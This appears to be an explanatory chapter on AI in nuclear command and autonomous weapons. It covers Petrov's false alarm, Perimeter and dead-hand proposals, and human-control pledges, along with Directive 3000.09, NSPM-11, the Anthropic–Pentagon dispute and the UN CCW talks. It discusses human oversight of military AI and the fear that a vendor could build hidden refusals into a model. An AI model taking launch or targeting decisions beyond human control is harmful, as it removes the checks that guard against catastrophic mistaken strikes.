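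Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also put the odds of a false alarm at only about even. The alarm was false, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

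The alarm and Petrov's correct judgment of it are well established. Whether he prevented a nuclear war, as many accounts say, is much less certain. He had no authority to launch. His report would have gone to senior officers, who could have waited for radar data before advising the Soviet leader. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision would have required confirmation from several systems. Russia had an interest in saying so, but the general point is plausible. We don't know what the leadership would have done if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, and much of the detail comes from his own accounts years later.

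His reasoning also would not have worked in every false alarm. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered NORAD's live computers, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. An officer who judged by the number of missiles would have believed the attack was real. American officers realised the mistake within minutes because the satellites and radars themselves showed no missiles.

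The two cases suggest different uses for AI. A program that knew about sunlight on clouds might have dismissed the 1983 alarm faster than Petrov did, if its designers had thought of that problem. But Petrov also asked whether five missiles made sense as an attack, which required some idea of what an American president might want. Agahi doubts that AI systems understand the political and military context well enough to make this judgment. Today's language models can discuss such context, but it would be hard to show that one would be reliable in an unprecedented event.

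### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

Soviet leaders worried that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. In 1985 the Soviet Union brought into service Perimeter, a system often known in the West as Dead Hand. According to people who worked on it, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. It would then use sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, radiation and ground shocks, and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting the launch order to the surviving missiles.

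Perimeter therefore still had a human in the loop, though a junior one who might know only that contact with Moscow had been lost. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and, by most accounts, rejected it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning turned out to be true. The system could calm Soviet leaders in this way, but it could not deter American leaders because Moscow kept it secret.

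In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked in American military education and research, proposed an American counterpart to Perimeter in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They thought more warning sensors or tougher communications might not restore that time. They suggested an AI system that could detect an attack, decide and direct the nuclear forces, using responses the president had chosen in advance. Their proposal went further than Perimeter, because software would have made the judgment that the Soviet system left to the officers in the bunker.

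Most replies were hostile. Luke O'Brien answered in the same magazine that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said no one was keener on military AI than he was, but that nuclear command was the one area where he paused. Critics also pointed out that submarines already solve most of the problem, because the president does not have to decide within minutes whether to use them. Lowther and McGiffin have since repeated their proposal.

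Suppose the yearly chance of a surprise attack on the American leadership is 1 in 10,000, and a dead hand would halve it. The dead hand makes the country safer only if its own chance of launching by mistake is below 1 in 20,000 a year. No amount of peacetime operation could demonstrate that reliability. Even a system with a 7% chance of a mistaken launch each year would get through 40 years without one about one time in 20.

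### What governments have promised

The commitments on AI and nuclear weapons sound alike but cover different parts of the process.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment that year. The United States included this wording in a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the version that other governments joined in November.

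On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first public commitment of the kind with the United States. The commitment doesn't mention the information behind the decision, so software could produce the whole warning assessment without violating it.

A month later, Congress included a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Under Section 1638, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The section is part of a law but sets no penalty, and it concentrates on carrying out the decision. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred spending on any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but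 Congress did not pass it as a separate law.

The widest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It isn't legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to Mennesson and Harjani, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

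The three Western governments thus opposed a demand that closely resembled their own policy. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, said the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. It also repeated their commitment to human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Russia said the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan objected that the resolution ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states manage their forces.

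| Commitment | Who made it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Informing and carrying out the president's decision |
| Joint statements, 2022 and 2025 | United States, Britain, France | Informing and carrying out the decision |
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | US Congress | Carrying out the decision, and related safeguards |
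| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command systems as a whole |

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

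Even the broader wording is loose enough that an analyst who confirms a program's assessment with a click is "involved" in informing the president. Mennesson and Harjani note that the UN resolution does not define human control or oversight either. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the principle into operational safeguards for human launch authority to mean anything. Such a safeguard might require two independent kinds of sensor, and at least one assessment made without AI, before anyone tells the president that an attack is under way. It might also require officers to tell the president which parts of the briefing came from software and what evidence contradicts them.

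### What the nuclear powers are doing

Strategic Command has supported using AI for everything short of the decision to launch. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told Congress in March 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions, with people keeping authority. The subject was still under discussion at the command's symposium in the summer of 2026, where the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, presented its early findings to practitioners (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*).

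It is hard to tell how far the work has gone. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, though some continued, such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that integration has begun but work on safety frameworks for it has not. Both may be right, since even low-priority work can move faster than the rules for it. The initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a fail-safe review, a systematic search for ways its weapons could be used by mistake or without authorization.

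China has not withdrawn from the 2024 understanding, but it is shortening its own decision time. For decades it kept most warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack, perhaps days later. The Pentagon's annual report on China's armed forces, published in December 2025, said China was building the ability to launch on warning, with satellites that could detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre three or four minutes after launch. Under such a system, Xi Jinping could keep complete control over the decision but have only a few minutes to make it, where his predecessors would have had hours or days.

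Russia has made no comparable public pledge with the United States on AI. The head of its missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, and nobody outside Russia knows how it works today. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand" during a quarrel on social media. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer in response. Neither the remark nor the order necessarily meant much militarily, but the exchange shows that a partly secret automatic system can serve as a threat.

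### What an unverifiable promise achieves

No government can check whether another is keeping this promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but the relevant software runs on some of the most secret networks in the world, and a government could change it the day after an inspection. The counting has also stopped for now, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

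The promise is also weak evidence of restraint, because most leaders give up nothing they want by making it. Leaders who have spent their careers acquiring power are unlikely to want a computer to decide whether their country is destroyed.

The promise is still worth having. It gives officials inside each government a reason to refuse if somebody proposes a dead hand, and it gives American and Chinese diplomats agreed wording to start from when they discuss harder questions, such as who checks a warning. It has also survived a change of government in Washington. The Trump administration joined the statement of October 2025, although it opposed the UN resolution. If a state automated its launch decision and another state found out, the second could point to a broken commitment, which may matter to allies even if it doesn't matter to the state that broke it. But the promise doesn't give a president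 more time to decide, and a government could fully comply with it while relying on software for everything the president knows.

### Does waiting weaken deterrence?

The case for a slower decision is that a president who waits during a real attack may lose 400 missiles, but one who launches on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. As long as submarines guarantee retaliation, an attacker gains little from the delay. Waiting also gives a rival less reason to fear a mistaken launch, and so less reason to strike first.

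Supporters of a fast response reply that retaliation is certain only if somebody is alive to order it. A submarine-launched missile could hit Washington before the conference call had finished, and an attack on communications could leave surviving commanders unable to reach the submarines. The silos also add to deterrence. An attacker might aim two warheads at each, or 800 in total, which is about half the warheads Russia has ready on its long-range forces. If the president might launch the missiles before those warheads land, the attacker has to consider that they could hit empty silos.

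Automation could also make the threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when a machine would carry it out. Unlike a machine, a human leader might hesitate to begin a war that would destroy his own country.

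This result supports the logic of a dead hand, but also gives a reason not to build one. The automated threat in the experiment protected a conquest, and if Russia can use such threats, NATO could be tempted to answer with its own. If two automatic systems each responded to the other, no one could stop them after a mistake. Participants were also told that the threat was automated. A real government would have to prove it, which is difficult for the same reason that a promise to keep a human in the loop is difficult to verify.

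The United States can make retaliation more certain without making it faster. It keeps aircraft that can relay orders if ground stations are destroyed, and a line of successors to the president, and it could invest more in both. These measures address the danger of a decapitating attack, the strongest part of Lowther and McGiffin's argument, without requiring anyone to trust a warning within minutes.

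Countries with smaller forces have fewer such choices. North Korea has no submarines that could hide reliably for months, and South Korea openly plans to strike North Korea's leaders in a war. A 2022 North Korean law says that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This may mean only that officers have standing orders to launch, since no public evidence shows that a computer would give the order. Either way, officers who received a false report of Kim Jong Un's death would have no time to check it.

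## Who sets the limits: the Pentagon's directive, Congress, the UN and the Anthropic dispute

The promise to keep a human in the loop covers only nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. An administration can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it. Members of Congress, diplomats at the United Nations and one AI company have also tried to set limits.

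### What the directive requires

The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon and counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a "specific target group", which can be a particular flotilla but not a type of ship.

The drone boat in the earlier example, which loses contact on its way to an invasion fleet, is semi-autonomous if its commander has told it to attack six landing ships that a satellite has just photographed. It is autonomous if the commander has told it to attack any landing ship it meets. A boat that can operate either way has to meet the rules for autonomous weapons.

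In either case, its design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a human in the loop or use that phrase. The Congressional Research Service applies the label to the directive's semi-autonomous category. A commander can exercise the judgment before launch by deciding where, when and against what the weapon may fire, so a boat that hunts landing ships for three hours with nobody watching could comply.

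The think tank CNAS (2023) called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks and wrote that changing it would have been very significant. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the old directive's ambiguities. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's crew with 50 seconds and a targeting officer with a day cannot exercise the same judgment. But a flexible standard restrains nobody until someone decides what it means for a particular weapon, and the directive leaves that decision to senior officials.

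Three Pentagon officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon goes through a second review before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that testers have tried it against an opponent who adapts, and that trained operators can understand it and switch it off. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask for instructions. If the algorithms, targets or setting later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

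Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process, as are supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so a drone boat could carry an automatic gun to protect itself. These defensive systems may fire only at "materiel", which means equipment, not people, but presumably includes piloted aircraft. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", which would surely include a war over Taiwan.

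### A target list is not a weapon

The directive does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines, or "systems that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion covers most of the software described in earlier sections, including Maven, the planning programs in the DASH trials, and language models that summarise intelligence. Under this directive, a program that proposes a thousand buildings for people to bomb does not need the two rounds of approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials that a drone needs if it picks one ship by itself.

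The exclusion can be defended because the law of war and the Pentagon's own targeting rules already govern the person who acts on a target list. The directive was written to address a different danger, "unintended engagements", which are chiefly attacks on people or objects the commander did not mean to hit. The Minab strike was not one of these, because the missile apparently hit the building officers had chosen.

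The directive also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and for training that teaches operators a system's limits. Both would be useful in decision support and would help to meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control. The Pentagon could extend them to targeting software without forbidding anything.

### Thirty days to adopt a new model

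Pentagon leaders spent 2026 trying to remove rules. Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy, issued in January, set the 30-day deadline for adopting new models. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any testing, contracting or hiring requirement that, like Directive 3000.09, does not come from a law.

In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists the memorandum's four themes as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

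The argument for speed is that delay also does harm. If approval takes 18 months, troops receive a model that is several generations old, and an opponent that buys faster will have a better one. An older model may also make mistakes that a newer one would avoid. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. They think the department has done only half of the work, because the advantage goes to the armed force that uses a technology widely and well, which requires trained people and somewhere to test the technology.

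Their main complaint is about testing. The Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed the same, so the results of one thorough test could stay valid for years. A language model does many tasks, and its developer replaces it every few months. NSPM-11 requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but according to Kane and Chaudhry it doesn't name an office to ensure this or provide money for it. They also cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That figure is weak evidence about Maven today, because the benchmark dates from 2025 and makes models answer from memory, whereas intelligence staff usually ask about documents they have supplied.

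Thirty days could be enough for a serious test of one task. To be 95% confident that a model makes a grave error in fewer than one case in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases without such an error. If an expert takes 15 minutes to check each answer, the work takes 750 hours, or about a month for five people. But if staff use the model for 50 tasks, the Pentagon needs about 250 experts, and needs them again for the next model. Using several suppliers raises the number further. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in testing capacity or legal staff.

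The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request cut its independent testing office by two-thirds. An official who wants both speed and assurance could keep the 30-day rule and increase the office's budget. Keeping the deadline while cutting the budget makes it likely that users in the field will discover the faults.

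*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, raises a different objection, arguing that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

### The directive's overdue revision

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. By late September the government had not published a new version, according to Tan Jingjing (2026), who summarised a Washington Post investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. It appears not to have published one since, so the 2023 text is still the public rule. Crowell warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

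Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the online journal Just Security, observes that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" and recommends updating the Pentagon's terms rather than replacing them.

The existing terms assume that one can point to the weapon and to the moment when a person selects the target. Suppose a program identifies 40 vehicles in satellite pictures, an officer approves all 40 with one click, and drones destroy them. Because an operator has selected a discrete group of targets, the drones probably count as semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even if the officer looked at none of the pictures. Now suppose an AI agent at headquarters detects the vehicles and orders the drones to attack. Each drone still goes only where it is sent, but no person has selected the targets. The network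 as a whole fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system, although no single machine in it does.

A revision could deal with such cases by taking into account what the operator saw and decided, as well as whether an operator was involved. It could also narrow the definition of an autonomous weapon so that fewer programmes need approval, and either change could be presented as an update.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

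While the Pentagon was loosening its own rules, it was in a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep some limits on the use of its model, Claude. At the start of 2026, Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's most secret networks. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Under the January strategy, however, officials were to include terms allowing "any lawful use" in AI contracts.

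In February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of military contracts and that the government had created mainly with foreign adversaries in mind. The war with Iran began the next day.

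The Pentagon based its designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In March a federal judge in California suspended the designation under one law. In August the California court found that this designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

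On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Because the two courts ruled on different laws, Anthropic could win in California and remain excluded under the Washington ruling.

The government's best argument is that elected officials, rather than companies, should set the limits on military AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. A missile manufacturer does not tell the Air Force which targets it may hit. If each supplier wrote its own limits, a commander using eight models would have to remember eight sets of rules, and might have to ask a company during a battle whether a use was allowed. The Pentagon also said it did not want to carry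 out mass surveillance or use weapons without human involvement. By that account, Anthropic's limits did not block anything it planned to do, but it objected to the company having a veto.

Anthropic's best argument is that a seller knows its product's faults. Amodei said that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with personal data. The government can lawfully buy location records and browsing histories, and a model can assemble them into a detailed picture of someone's life, so "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. A customer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere, so the Pentagon could have solved its problem by ending the contract. The designation also punished the company.

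The security argument, which won in September, is that a missile does not change after delivery, whereas an AI developer trains every new version of its model and could build in refusals that nobody notices until a war. This is a real concern about any AI supplier, but a weaker reason to single out a company that stated its limits openly. Anthropic also told the California court that it could not switch off or alter a model already running on the government's classified systems.

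NSPM-11 addresses the problem more generally. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to the government, it requires a guarantee that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without federal knowledge and approval. This rule applies to all vendors regardless of their opinions. But the memorandum also contains a much broader provision. Crowell notes that it directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy.

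The dispute had little to do with how the military used Claude in Iran, because neither of Anthropic's two limits applied to the searching and summarizing that Claude did for Maven's users. The dispute also showed that a supplier's limit can be short-lived, because the Pentagon had cleared seven other companies by 1 May.

### The Senate committee's draft

Congress could replace these shifting policies with a law. On 10 June, five days after NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee also proposed to write much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including the senior reviews. Neither a new directive nor the Barrier Removal Board could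 then remove those reviews.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explains it in more detail. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. Those in charge must receive enough data to monitor it. The system must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much as aviation authorities collect them from pilots. The independent testing office would have to ensure that systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would leave that office with a third of its former funding.

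The committee also proposed to ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. Its protections against domestic surveillance, one of the two subjects of the Anthropic dispute, are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

Most of the text comes from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft, so the provisions have some support from both parties. But the draft has no force until both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it, and provisions often change or disappear before then. The same draft proposed a command for uncrewed systems, and the Pentagon's memo of 30 November on that command allowed for that possibility.

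### Bans and restrictions in the UN draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. An expert group drafted elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026.

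The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon counts as autonomous even if a person has set the target's parameters, so the draft would cover a boat programmed to attack any landing ship, as the American directive does.

The first part of the draft prohibits the use of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, including those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. The second part allows other autonomous weapons under restrictions. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its own mission significantly, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. States should also confine its attacks to military objects,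 train its operators and take steps against automation bias.

The prohibitions mostly restate existing law, since a weapon that cannot be used legally is already illegal to use. The restrictions would add more, because the law of war does not specify how many attacks a machine may make before a person checks on it. But the draft says only that states "should" observe them, which is weaker than "shall". Its central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is about as flexible as the Pentagon's.

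The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants firmer rules. In August, it and the UN's leadership called for two bans, one on weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and one on weapons that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The draft partly met both demands. The ICRC still called a later version a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and urged the group to adopt it in full.

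### What the United States and Russia removed

The group adopted its report by consensus in early September, after American and Russian diplomats cut several passages on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, says they forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan Jingjing's summary adds that they also removed requirements for systems to work predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. The meeting was closed to campaigners, and the UN's cameras were off. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

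According to the same summary, some of the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. The United States thus opposed including some of its own requirements in an international text while they still applied at home, as it had with the UN resolution on nuclear command. A government may do this to stay free to change its policy, and Washington was revising the directive at the time.

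The remaining text was still open to different readings. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate says that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon.

### The November review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the group's work. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of this majority, and cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement.

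The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that any rules must allow for states' defence interests. China has taken a position between the camps. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few armed forces would want one. The ban would cover only weapons that are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations, so it would not apply to a swarm that could be switched off.

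Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the final night. The majority first gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, a text proposed that states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

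The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument by consensus. Its members will decide afterwards whether the result should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ambassador's description is hard to accept because any member can still block a treaty in 2028. But the talks would have stopped if the conference had ended with no mandate, and Russia had blocked even the agenda on the first day.

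Opponents of a treaty have a serious argument that a country that obeyed a ban could not tell whether its rival did, because an autonomous weapon can look the same as a remotely controlled one. Supporters can answer that the law of war also forbids many acts that inspectors cannot prevent, and that clear rules still affect what officers order and what companies build. Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Campaigners did this with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban.

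### The same mistaken target under each rule

All these rules mainly concern weapons that act by themselves or who may restrict the government, but the most serious error in this history happened with people in charge. As in Minab, an old database could wrongly list a school as military, software could recommend it as a target, and an officer could approve the strike without seeing newer evidence.

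| Rule | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | None, since the weapon hits what the officer chose |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | Tests might reveal the problem if they used real target files |
| Anthropic's two limits | No, if a person decides | None |
| Senate committee's draft | Probably, since it covers military AI as well as weapons | Investigators could trace the error, and staff could report earlier ones |
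| UN draft of December 2025 | No | None |
| UN clause on human review, cut in September 2026 | Perhaps | None, if the officer's approval counted as a review |

The clause that the United States and Russia removed looks like the closest fit, but it would have prevented the error only if it had required evidence from a separate source. The existing duty to verify targets, which applies whether or not software is involved, gives some support for requiring such evidence.

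The Senate committee's records and repository would help more, though mostly after a first mistake had been made. If a system logs the age of the data behind each recommendation, an auditor can count how many approved targets relied on ten-year-old files and tell the commander before the next wave of strikes. The repository would work only if its reports reached the people who maintain the target lists. The analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab did not reach them.
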